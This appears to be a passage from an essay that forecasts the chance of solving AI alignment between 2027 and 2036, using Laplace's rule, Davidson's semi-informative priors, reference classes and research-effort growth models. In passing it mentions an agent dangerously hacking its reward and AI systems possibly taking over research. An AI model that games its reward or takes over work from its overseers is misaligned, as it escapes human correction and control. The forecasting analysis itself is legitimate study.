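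A forecaster who can't decide whether the start date is 1960, 2000 or 2016 might weight them equally and average the forecasts, which gives 29% under Laplace's rule. If the start date means the time from which a solution became possible, this is too low, because such a long run of failures would be unlikely if the problem had been solvable since 1960. Under Laplace's rule, 66 failures in a row had a 1 in 67 chance, compared with 1 in 11 for ten failures. Accounting for this raises the weight on 2016 from 33% to 64% and the combined forecast to 39%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, none of the records is very surprising, and the same adjustment moves the forecast only from 7.2% to 7.4%.

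The start date could even be in the future. If Hubinger and Leike are right that the hard part of alignment begins only when models surpass the people supervising them, the failures so far may be weak evidence about it, and the count of relevant failures is zero. Laplace's rule would then give a 91% chance of a solution within ten years, which is absurd for a problem that nobody has been able to attempt properly. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance is 9.2%. It falls to 4.8% if such models arrive only at the end of 2031, because that leaves five years for trials before the end of 2036.

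### Years in which little was tried

Davidson faced the same choice for AGI and considered dates much further apart. Besides 1956 and 5000 BC, he tried 1650, around when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols; 1945, the date of the first digital computer; and 2000, by which time people could afford computing power roughly comparable to the brain's. The table gives some of his forecasts of AGI by 2036.

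| First-trial probability | 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 43% | 20% | | |
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |

As with alignment, the date matters less when the first-trial probability is low. The 5000 BC column is an exception, because nearly seven thousand failures outweigh any starting belief in the table.

Davidson counted ancient years as fractions of a trial, which limited the effect of including the millennia before 1956. Including them lowered Laplace's forecast from 20% to between 5% and 7%, and the forecast with a first-trial probability of 1/100 from 8.9% to between 4% and 5%. He took this as a reason to avoid the top of his preferred range. In his central estimate, he gave a start date of 1956 a weight of 85% and a start date of 2000 a weight of 15%.

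The early years of alignment deserve similar treatment. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the safety problems they listed had "received so little study in the past", and suggested that the systems of the time may have been too simple to show them. For example, an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. But they found a sizeable body of earlier work on safe exploration and distributional shift, so problems on the same list can have different start dates.

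If each of the 40 years from 1961 to 2000 counts as a tenth of a trial, they add four failures instead of 40. Laplace's forecast from Wiener's date then rises from 13% to 24%, close to the running example's 27%, and the forecast at 1/100 rises from 5.7% to 7.2%. The tenth is a guess, and the years after 2000 weren't equal either, because the number of researchers grew. But a forecaster who dates the problem to Wiener's article doesn't have to accept the lowest row of forecasts.

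Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the first-trial probability, which should depend on the version of the problem. Someone forecasting a solution to the five problems of 2016 might count from that year and set the probability at 1/20, which gives a 26% chance for 2027 to 2036. Someone forecasting a method that works on a superintelligence might count from 2000 and set it at 1/300, which gives 3.0%. If they swapped start dates but kept their first-trial probabilities, their forecasts would be 18% and 3.1%.

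## Choosing the first-trial probability from similar hard problems

The first-trial probabilities of 1/20 and 1/300 for the two versions of alignment were guesses. Davidson bases his values for AGI on the record of other hard problems, but he calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak and says a reader could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

In Davidson's procedure, a forecaster lists several reference classes that might bear on how long the project will take, derives a value or a limit for the first-trial probability from each one, and weights the results by how relevant each class seems. The forecaster can set the weights by formula or by judgment.

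For the second step, it is easier to begin with the chance of success over a few decades than with the chance in a single year. With one virtual success, if a problem has a chance q of being solved in its first m years, then

N = 1 + m(1 − q)/q.

Davidson illustrates the procedure with invented numbers. If a quarter of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years, N is 1 + 20 × 3 = 61, and the first-trial probability is 1/61. If technologies as important for automation as AGI appear less than once a century, the probability is below 1/100. If scientific fields reach ambitious goals often enough to deserve more than a 5% chance in their first 50 years, N is less than 951, so the probability is above 1/951. Someone who sees AGI as a large collection of computer science problems might give the 1/61 figure little weight and settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

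### Davidson's four classes

Davidson used four reference classes for his actual estimate. He claims only that he could get a somewhat meaningful number out of each, not that they are the most relevant ones.

| Reference class | First-trial probability for AGI | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
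| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He combined these by judgment into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, favoring the upper end, and picked 1/300, "perhaps higher", as a single figure. He puts the least trust in the class with the best data, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

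His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists scientific and technological successes as evidence for the first class.

| Achievement | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom bomb, starting before physicists knew of the strong nuclear force | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| Relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
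| Moon landing and jumbo jet, starting before powered flight | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| Three billion internet users, starting from the first general-purpose digital computer | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
| Standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Periodic table, starting from Lavoisier's list of elements | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| Rapid sequencing, synthesis and editing of DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
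| Solar panels supplying 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| Steam engines supplying 80% of US power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

The supplement counts the two DNA achievements as one item. Counting them separately gives eleven durations, with the median of 75 years and mean of 78 that Davidson reports. Taken at face value, these figures suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

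Davidson's conservative estimate is 1/300, partly because AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list and may require thousands of separate systems. He also suspects that fields do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a goal chosen in advance.

The list confirms that suspicion. Nobody in 1895 was looking for a unified theory of forces that physicists had not yet discovered. The entries for solar panels and steam engines mostly measure how long an existing invention took to spread. The Moon landing comes closest to a goal set in advance, but its entry starts 61 years before the US government committed to a landing. The durations show that large advances often take between a few decades and a century and a half, but they are weaker evidence about how often a field reaches a particular target.

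Davidson is more confident in the lower limit. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives a field a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a century, and he thinks going lower would be overconfident. In Open Philanthropy's summary of his work, the minimum is a 5% chance in the first 50 years, which implies a lower limit of about 1/950.

### Survivorship bias

Davidson chose the examples because they had succeeded, which is the main reason he cut his estimate by a factor of three. Studying only the cases that passed some selection causes an error called survivorship bias, which can be large even when every date on a list is correct.

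Suppose researchers pose ten new problems every year for a century, and every problem has a 1% chance of being solved in each year it stays open. At the end of the century they have solved about 368 of the 1,000 problems. The solved ones took 28 years on average, although the true average wait is 100 years. The average for solved problems is too low because it leaves out most of the problems with long waits, which are still open.

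The correct calculation includes the open problems. The 1,000 problems have spent a total of about 36,800 years unsolved. Dividing the 368 solutions by those years gives 1% a year, the rate we started with.

Real lists of successes also leave out unsolved problems. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960, including the Adams conjecture, which took 8 years, the Weil conjectures (24), the Burnside conjecture (60) and the Heawood conjecture (78). These four took about 43 years on average. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, can't appear on such a list until somebody proves it.

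A list can also make solutions look slower than they are. A conjecture that someone proves within a few months seldom becomes famous, so a list of famous conjectures contains too few easy ones. Survivorship bias makes solutions look quicker, and nobody knows how nearly the two errors cancel in any particular list.

### How long conjectures take to prove

In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in New Scientist that P versus NP had a roughly 50% chance of being settled by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. They based the estimate on 18 solved mathematical problems, and a reader objected that they had left out unsolved ones. Another critic objected that the number of mathematicians and the quality of their tools had changed too much for old waiting times to be a guide.

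Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, started with Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and found the year of statement, and of any resolution, for 144 of them. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of these and 84 were still open. The dates gave the time to resolution for each settled conjecture and the age of each open one.

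They also had to allow for growth in the number of conjectures stated each year, which had risen by about 2% a year, close to the growth of world population. At that rate, mathematicians posed only about 37% as many conjectures in a given year as they did 50 years later. Long waits are therefore rarer in the record than they would be if mathematicians had always posed conjectures at the same rate.

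This growth can also be used to test whether the list is complete. Recent conjectures should greatly outnumber old ones, but Hisano and Sornette found that the open conjectures on the list were older overall than expected, and concluded that many conjectures with middling waits were missing. When they dropped every wait shorter than 20 years, both the open and the settled conjectures fitted the expected curve, except for the four longest waits.

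Hisano and Sornette then simulated lists of conjectures, drawing the waiting times from four different distributions, and adjusted each distribution until the results resembled the real list. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year (an average wait of 100 years) fitted slightly better than distributions with a power-law tail. The differences were not significant, and they preferred the constant rate because it was simplest. They concluded that they "cannot really reject" it, though about half a dozen of the solved conjectures fit it badly.

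They forecast a 41% chance that P versus NP, which is still open, would be solved by 2024, but this seems to be a mistake. At 1% a year, a problem still open in 2012 has an 11% chance of being solved in the next twelve years, or about 13% if the rate grows by 2% a year. A constant 1% a year gives 41% over 53 years, which is the time from 1971, when P versus NP was posed, to 2024. They appear to have calculated the chance as of 1971, and so counted years that had already passed without a solution.

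Davidson's 1/170 comes from the other dataset, a list of conjectures from Wikipedia, which Sempere later examined. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how AI Impacts analysed the list with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that uses unfinished cases. If 100 conjectures reach the age of 50 years still open and mathematicians prove two of them in the following year, the estimated survival function falls by 2% at that age. An open conjecture that is 50 years old today counts in the calculation for every year up to its fiftieth and then drops out.

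The resulting survival function closely follows a constant hazard rate of about 0.6% a year, or 1 in 169, which means that half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years. The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the estimated survival function reaches zero there and the spreadsheet's fitting function can't handle zeros. Bergal warns that few data points cover the longest waits, and that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has proved it.

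The two rates imply a 9.5% and a 5.8% chance that alignment will be solved in 2027 to 2036. They agree to within a factor of two, but this is only modest support because both lists come from Wikipedia and are incomplete. Sempere's doubts about the 2020 update, which seemed to record no new proofs, also apply to Bergal's figure.

### Whether conjectures have a constant hazard rate

A constant hazard rate for the whole list is surprising. Conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and the easier ones tend to be solved first, so the average rate among those still open should fall with age, as it did for the mixture of easy and hard problems in the Lindy section.

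Two features of the data could hide a falling rate. The number of mathematicians has grown, so an old conjecture now receives more attention in a year than it did when it was new. The list may also omit easy conjectures, whose early solutions would have raised the rate at young ages. Neither dataset is large enough to distinguish a constant rate from a falling one hidden by these effects.

This uncertainty matters less for alignment than it might seem. Davidson uses a first-trial probability of 1/170 with one virtual success, so the 26 failures reduce the estimate, and the ten-year forecast is 4.9% instead of 5.8%. His prior also implies a median wait of 169 years at the outset, longer than the 117 years in the data. A first-trial probability of 1/118 would match the median in the data and give a ten-year forecast of 6.5%.

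The rates may already be out of date. Scientific American reports that language models have helped mathematicians solve some of Paul Erdős's open problems, and that in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input.

### Too many breakthroughs

Davidson's two remaining classes only set upper limits. One is based on how often technologies have transformed work and society. He assumes that two such developments have occurred and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind, so its first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He admits that history may contain no development comparable to AGI, in which case the number means little. The class is even less useful for alignment, since a method that makes AI systems behave as intended would not have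 to transform work by itself.

The other limit comes from checking the first-trial probability against similar projects. A probability that is reasonable for one ambitious project should be reasonable for similar ones too. Applying it to all of them gives an expected number of breakthroughs, and a forecaster who finds that number absurd should lower the probability.

Davidson derives the limit of 1/100 by supposing that scientific fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies and that he expects fewer than 0.5 of them in a decade. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the limit is 1/300. These limits follow if each technology has already gone about a hundred years without success, because those failures lower the chance for the next decade. If work on all ten had just begun, the limits would be stricter, at about 1/190 and 1/390. He puts little weight on the precise figures.

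The same check works for alignment. Suppose there are 50 research problems about as ambitious as alignment, all open since 2000. A first-trial probability of 1/20 gives each an 18% chance of being solved in 2027 to 2036, so we should expect nine solutions in those ten years. With 1/100 we should expect 3.7, and with 1/300 about 1.5. A forecaster who expects two solutions should use about 1/215 for alignment, unless they have a reason to think it is easier than the others. The difficulty is deciding which problems belong among the 50, because we should expect more than nine solutions if they are small engineering problems and fewer than two if they are as hard as curing ageing.

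### Reference classes for alignment

Davidson's first class consists of technologies that many experts think feasible and that a serious field is trying to build. Alignment fits this class less well than AGI does. In 2001, few people worked on alignment, and they did not form a recognised field. Davidson treats each year of sustained effort as a mild sign that a goal is promising, since researchers would tend to give up on a hopeless one, but a handful of enthusiasts may persist either way. He can also cite the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, whereas there is no equally clear example of people reliably directing something far more intelligent than themselves. His conservative 1/300 therefore seems a better starting point for alignment than his optimistic 1/50.

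Computer security resembles alignment in that a solution has to work against an intelligent opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Since at least the 1970s, engineers have tried and failed to build general-purpose systems that attackers can't break into. This one unsolved problem is only weak evidence about the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/51 or lower, the chance of fifty failures in a row is at least 1/2, so the record is evidence against very high values but does little to distinguish 1/100 from 1/1000. Many narrower security problems have been solved, and a forecaster who includes them might choose 1/100.

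One reference class is dangerous technologies that engineers made acceptably safe. The first commercial steam engine dates from 1712, and boiler explosions still killed many people for most of the nineteenth century. If boilers were reasonably safe by about 1900, the job took 188 years, and treating that as the median time to a solution gives a first-trial probability of 1/189. The end date is debatable, because safety improved gradually through better valves, materials and inspections. The class also suffers from survivorship bias, because it includes steam engines and aeroplanes, which became safe and remained in use, but leaves out technologies like the hydrogen airship, which airlines abandoned after the Hindenburg disaster of 1937. And engineers could learn from boiler explosions, but learning from accidents may not be possible with a superintelligence.

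The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses astronomy to show what happens when such learning is impossible. By AD 500, scholars had settled on the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth, and they held to it for about 1,100 years, until Galileo used his telescope to see moons circling Jupiter. Someone forecasting from elapsed time in the year 1000 would have considered the problem solved. If alignment researchers could agree on a wrong answer in the same way, we should measure the time to a correct solution, which may be far longer than the time to an agreed one. But a single case can't show how often a field settles on a wrong answer.

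Philosophy is relevant to the versions of alignment that ask what an AI ought to want. People have argued about the basis of ethics for about 2,400 years, and using that as the median wait gives alignment a 0.4% chance of being solved in 2027 to 2036. It would be wrong to count every ancient year as a full trial, just as it would be wrong to count Bronze Age years that way for AGI. The list of open philosophical problems is also biased towards failure, because questions tend to leave philosophy once people learn how to answer them, as questions about motion and matter did when they became physics. A first-trial probability around 1/1000 allows for both points, but I would not argue with someone who preferred 1/300 or 1/3000.

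The table combines these classes, with the mathematical conjectures added, using weights that are only an example.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036 | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | 1/300 | 3.0% | 35% |
| Safety engineering | 1/189 | 4.5% | 25% |
| Computer science and security | 1/100 | 7.4% | 15% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.9% | 15% |
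| Philosophy and untested theories | 1/1000 | 1.0% | 10% |

The weighted average is 4.1%, or 4.0% after adjusting the weights for how well each class predicted 26 years of failure. Any choice of weights gives an answer between 1.0% and 7.4%. The real uncertainty is wider, because each first-trial probability could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Olah's scale of difficulty, which Hubinger used to argue that alignment may be as hard as the Apollo programme, is also a set of reference classes with one example in each. We can get N for a level by treating the time its example took as the median wait and adding one.

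| Level | Time taken by the example | N | Chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Five years, by assumption | 6 | 24% |
| Steam engine | 188 years, from the first commercial engine to reasonably safe boilers | 189 | 4.5% |
| Apollo, counted from the US commitment in 1961 | 8 years | 9 | 23% |
| Apollo, counted from the rocket equation of 1903 | 66 years | 67 | 9.8% |
| P versus NP | 172 years, if it takes another 117 | 173 | 4.8% |
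| Impossible | No solution | None | 0% |

The figure for P versus NP is Bergal's half-life plus the 55 years the problem has already been open. It is the least reliable figure in the table, because mathematicians might settle the question next year or never.

The levels are out of order when measured in years. Steam engines took longer than Apollo under either start date, and about as long as the estimate for P versus NP. Which Apollo row suits alignment depends on how much groundwork already exists. In 1961 the United States had working rockets, decades of theory and a government willing to pay for the rest. A forecaster who thinks alignment is at that stage should start counting now, which gives a 56% chance of a solution within ten years. One who thinks alignment still lacks basic theory comparable to the rocket equation has no reason to use either row.

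Placing alignment at the Apollo level, counted from 1903, gives a ten-year forecast only about twice as high as placing it at the P versus NP level. The two levels differ more in the kind of work that remains. Apollo employed hundreds of thousands of people at its peak, and much of the work left in 1961 was engineering that money could speed up. Far fewer people have worked on P versus NP, and hiring more would help only if some of them had a new idea.

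## Counting research effort instead of years

The forecasts so far have counted 2001 and 2026 as one failed trial each, although only a handful of people worked on alignment in 2001 and several hundred did in 2026. Even more will probably work on it from 2027 to 2036. A forecaster can allow for this growth by defining a trial as an amount of research instead of a year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's preferred definition of this kind roughly triples the forecast for 2027 to 2036, from 3.0% to 9.5%. Another definition that sounds just as natural can raise it to 84%.

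### Three ways to define a trial

Davidson modelled three definitions, which differ in how quickly extra research becomes less useful.

| A trial is | Extra researchers in the same year | Research in later years | Trials per year if the field grows at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year (one person working for a year) | Add as much as the first ones | Adds as much as early research | Rise faster and faster |
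| A 1% rise in the number of researchers within a year | Add less and less | Adds as much as early research | Rise by the same amount each year |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years so far | Add less and less | Adds less than early research | Stay constant |

Suppose a field has done 500 researcher-years of work and employs 100 people, then doubles its staff to 200 for the coming year. If a trial is a researcher-year, the year contains 200 trials instead of 100. If a trial is a 1% rise in that year's effort, counted from one researcher-year, the year contains 532 instead of 463, because doubling the staff adds about 70 steps of 1%. If a trial is a 1% rise in the field's total effort to date, the year contains 34 instead of 18.

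Suppose the field keeps 200 people for another decade. The total will by then have reached 2,500 researcher-years, so the next year's 200 will raise it by 8%, or about eight trials. Under the other two definitions, a year with 200 people contains as many trials as it did ten years before.

Davidson prefers to count 1% rises in total research effort. He thinks that counting rises within a year gives plausible results but has less theory behind it, and that counting single researcher-years is unreasonable.

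### The growth model

The theory is a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive, while ideas get harder to find if it is negative.

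Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A = k × R^(1/(1 − φ)),

where R is total researcher-years so far and k is a constant. This holds only if φ is below 1. If φ is 0.5, the exponent is 2 and a 1% rise in total effort raises the level of technology by 2.01%. If φ is −1, the same rise in effort raises it by about 0.5%. Whatever the value of φ, equal percentage rises in effort produce equal percentage rises in technology.

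Davidson keeps φ below 1 because of the historical record. If φ were exactly 1, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers. But during the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate.

Davidson also has to assume that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which he admits isn't a trivial claim. A forecaster could instead assume that each equal absolute rise has the same chance. If φ is zero, this means counting single researcher-years again. Davidson prefers percentages because his uncertainty about how much progress AGI requires spans several orders of magnitude, and because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1%.

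The model is harder to apply to alignment, because nobody has a measure of the overall level of alignment technology and the evidence about φ comes from economies and established industries. A young field might have φ well above zero, since early results give later researchers something to work with. But the definition is the same for any φ below 1. It assumes that equal percentage rises in progress have equal chances of solving alignment, which is a matter of judgment, and a forecaster who rejects that assumption should reject the definition too.

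### Converting years into effort

The forecaster still needs a first-trial probability for a 1% rise in effort. Davidson derives it from the one for calendar years. He assumes the calendar-year forecast is right for a research field growing at a typical rate, then adjusts it up for faster-growing fields and down for slower-growing ones.

For the typical growth rate he uses 4.3% a year, the rate at which the effective number of researchers in the United States grew from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, the number rises by 1% 4.2 times a year (ln 1.043 / ln 1.01), so a probability of 1 in 300 per calendar year becomes about 1 in 1,266 per 1% rise. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, which gives 10.5 rises of 1%, so each year of it counts as 2.5 typical years.

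A forecaster can therefore skip the 1% rises and count in typical years. If total effort grows at a rate g, each calendar year counts as

r = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.043)

typical years. Multiplying the numbers of past and future years by r in the basic formula for one virtual success gives the chance of a solution in the next m years:

rm / (N − 1 + r(n + m)).

For AGI by 2036, r is 2.48, n is 64, m is 16 and N is 300, so the chance is 39.7/497, or 8.0%. Davidson calculates 7.9%, compared with 4.2% for calendar years. The table gives more of his results.

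| Trials counted by | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/1000 per calendar year | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Effort growing 3% a year | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Effort growing 7% a year | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% |
| Effort growing 11% a year | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% |
| Effort growing 16% a year | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% |
| Effort growing 21% a year | 5.3% | 11% | 16% |

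The growth rates range from 3% to 21% because he found no direct record of the number of AI researchers and had to use substitutes. Attendance at the largest conferences grew 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. AI publications in one international dataset grew 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but only 3% a year in the last decade of that period. He chose 11% because peer-reviewed AI papers had grown 11.4% a year for twenty years.

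The typical growth rate is also uncertain. A few large, slow-growing fields dominate the American average, and Davidson thinks smaller fields may well grow faster. When he used 8.6%, the top of the range for individual fields, his central estimate fell from 7.9% to 5.1%.

### How many people work on alignment

The best available counts of alignment researchers come from listing the organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimating each one's full-time staff, mostly from team pages and published work. This gives about 300 people in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, but they were not looking for a technical solution, so a count of trials should leave them out.

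Doubling in three years would mean growth of 26% a year. But the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 and were missing from the earlier list, so part of the increase comes from better counting. An exponential curve fitted to the 2025 list from 2010 onwards gives 21% a year.

That curve is also biased, because it treats each organisation as having had its 2025 staff since its foundation. Google DeepMind, for example, contributes 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the early numbers too high and the estimated growth too slow. For 2015, the curve gives about 50 people, but one researcher who was in the field then doubts that there were more than 30. The 2022 count instead assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing, and it gave a growth rate of 28% a year.

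The totals are probably too low as well. They leave out many teams in China and university researchers whose groups don't call themselves safety groups. The 2025 list has ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, while a member of the centre counts about 18. Some staff at the listed organisations do other work, though. An undercount by a constant factor wouldn't affect r, which depends only on growth.

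Counting papers gives a much faster growth rate. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the number of AI safety papers accepted at major conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or about 107% a year. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The fastest growth was between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580.

Part of this growth is new effort, but some must come from machine-learning researchers who turned to safety once it became fashionable. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences had a link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with only about 150 of 954 in the first part of 2026. Most of the newcomers are therefore missing from the lists of organisations. The growth rate of papers also covers just five years, so it can't describe the period since 2000.

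A growth rate of 20% a year is reasonable for the running example, because it fits the data about as well as 21%. With 600 people in 2025, it implies seven or eight in 2001, which is believable, and about 720 in 2026.

### The running example with growing effort

At 20% growth, r is 4.33, so the 26 failed years count as 113 typical years and the next ten count as 43.

| Growth in total effort | Typical years per calendar year | Chance in 2027 to 2036, first-trial probability 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/2 |
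|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (typical) | 1.0 | 3.0% | 7.4% | 27% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 5.9% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 20% | 4.3 | 9.5% | 17.0% | 28% |
| 28% | 5.9 | 11.5% | 18.9% | 28% |

Faster growth matters most to forecasters who thought the problem was hard. It barely affects Laplace's forecast, because growth adds failed trials to the past as well as new trials to the future. If the field keeps growing at its past rate, the earlier ceiling of 28% still applies.

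The forecast depends on how fast the field grows. If the number of researchers stays at its 2026 level until 2036, the total rises by a smaller percentage each year, and the chance is 5.4% at 1/300 and 9.9% at 1/100. If growth speeds up to 40% a year, the chance is 14% at 1/300 and 24% at 1/100.

The formula also assumes that some work took place before the start date, because a percentage rise from zero is infinite. Davidson therefore supposes that AI research was already growing steadily by 1956. The same assumption for alignment implies about 38 researcher-years before 2001, but a reasonable estimate could be five, depending on whether essays like Wiener's count. Starting from five adds the equivalent of 48 typical years of failure, which lowers the forecast from 9.5% to 8.6% at 1/300 and from 17% to 14% at 1/100.

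The number of virtual successes matters more here than it did with calendar years, because there are more failed trials to update on. With half a virtual success instead of one, Davidson's central estimate for AGI falls from 7.9% to 5.8%. The forecast for alignment falls from 9.5% to about 7.3% at 1/300, and from 17% to about 11% at 1/100.

A forecaster who can't choose between counting calendar years and counting effort can give them equal starting weight. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of 26 years without a solution was 92% when counting years and 73% when counting effort, so the weight on effort falls from 50% to 44%. The combined forecast is 5.9%, or 11% with a first-trial probability of 1/100.

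These forecasts don't hold far into the future, because the number of researchers can't keep growing at the same rate. At 1/300, the formula gives a median wait of 95 years, but 20% growth for 95 years would require 24 billion alignment researchers. Once the number of researchers levels off, each further 1% increase in total research takes longer than the last, so the forecast has a very long tail. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of AI researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. This gives a 40% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years and a 28% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years.

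### If every researcher-year counts equally

Optimists often count researcher-years and argue that, because most alignment work is recent, the problem has hardly had a serious attempt. If the field has 720 people in 2026 and grows 20% a year throughout, researchers will have done about 4,300 researcher-years of work by the end of 2026. They would do another 22,400 over the following ten years, making the total about six times as large.

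The Lindy rule with α = 1 estimates the probability of a solution by dividing future trials by the total of past and future trials. The table applies this rule to each kind of trial.

| A trial is | Trials from 2001 to 2026 | Trials from 2027 to 2036 | Chance of a solution by the Lindy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 26 | 10 | 28% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 476 | 183 | 28% |
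| A 1% rise in researchers within a year | 11,200 | 7,600 | 40% |
| One researcher-year | 4,300 | 22,400 | 84% |

The same rule applied to the same history gives probabilities from 28% to 84%. The only difference between the two extremes is whether we assume the 4,000th researcher-year was as likely to solve the problem as the fourth.

Davidson objects to counting each researcher-year equally mainly because failure then has no lasting effect on the forecast. If effort grows by 20% a year, the coming year always contains about a sixth of all the effort up to its end, so the Lindy rule always gives about a 17% chance of a solution that year. If alignment is still unsolved in 2126 and effort has kept growing at that rate, the ten-year forecast will be 84% again. Davidson finds it unreasonable that a thousand years of exponentially growing but unsuccessful work would leave a forecaster as confident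 as ever of success in the next year.

The definition also concentrates the chance of success in a short period. If a forecaster fixes the amount of effort a problem is likely to need and assumes that effort grows exponentially, the forecast has the field doing most of that work within a few years. Davidson saw no reason to think that AGI was much more likely after 50 years than after 30 or 70.

The 84% also depends on the Lindy rule, which assumes nothing about how hard the problem was at the start. Suppose the forecaster instead keeps the belief behind 1/300, a 25% chance of success in a field's first century at typical growth. For a field that began with seven or eight people, this implies a median requirement of about 35,000 researcher-years and a 36% chance of success in 2027 to 2036. The same forecaster would have given alignment only about a 0.6% chance in 2001 to 2010, when fewer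 than 50 people worked on it. Treating each 1% rise in total effort as a trial would have given 13% for those ten years, which is much too high for such a small field.

Davidson's preferred definition also has an unreasonable consequence for a field that began very small, because it counts growth from eight people to sixteen as much as growth from 800 to 1,600. AI research already had some academic standing in 1956, but alignment did not in 2001. A forecaster who takes this seriously might raise the estimate part of the way from 9.5% towards 36%, or count from a later start date.

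A median requirement in researcher-years may be the easiest figure to argue about.

| Median effort required, judged in 2000 | Chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 researcher-years | 61% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% |

The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, enough to supply a million person-years in two and a half years. Most weren't researchers, so the comparison is loose. But if alignment needs an effort on that scale, the field is unlikely to finish by 2036, even if it grows by 20% a year from its current size.

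### Counting observers

A version of Gott's argument reaches the 84% without using research productivity. Gott assumed that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's lifetime, but the people who ask when AGI will arrive are not spread evenly over time, because interest in the question has grown. If we treat someone asking today as a random member of everyone who will ever ask, they are more likely to live near the end of the period in which people ask, because most of those people do. If the number of people asking grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling time.

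At 20% growth, alignment research effort doubles every 3.8 years. A researcher-year picked at random from all those that people will ever spend on the problem has a 50% chance of falling in the last 3.8 years. The median wait is therefore 3.8 years, and the chance of a wait under ten years is 84%. This is the same calculation as before, but it uses Gott's premise instead of assuming that all researcher-years are equally productive.

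Caves's objection also applies here. Once we know how many researcher-years have gone into the problem, we need a prior for how many it requires, and the premise supplies one only if the forecaster has no other beliefs about that number.

Another weakness of the observer argument is that it estimates when people will stop working on alignment, which could happen without a solution. Funders might lose interest, governments might ban the development of advanced AI, or AI systems might take over the research. Even if the argument were sound, 84% would be the chance that people stop by 2036 for any reason, and a forecaster would still have to decide how much of that to assign to a solution. The 84% also depends on the field growing. If the number of people stays at 720, the chance falls to about 63%.

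### Quality and duplicated work

Counting heads gives every researcher equal weight, but in most fields a small share of people produce a large share of the results. One rule of thumb is that half the contributions come from the square root of the number of contributors, or about 27 people out of 720. If progress depends mainly on such people, and their number grows with the square root of the total, then a field whose headcount grows by 20% a year grows in effective size by about 9.5% a year.

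Putting 9.5% straight into the formula would be a mistake, though. The same rule presumably also lowers the typical growth rate in other fields, and r is the ratio of the two rates, so halving both leaves it unchanged. Davidson makes this point about researchers who get in each other's way when they work at the same time. Quality and duplication affect r only if they are worse in alignment than in the fields the 4.3% comes from.

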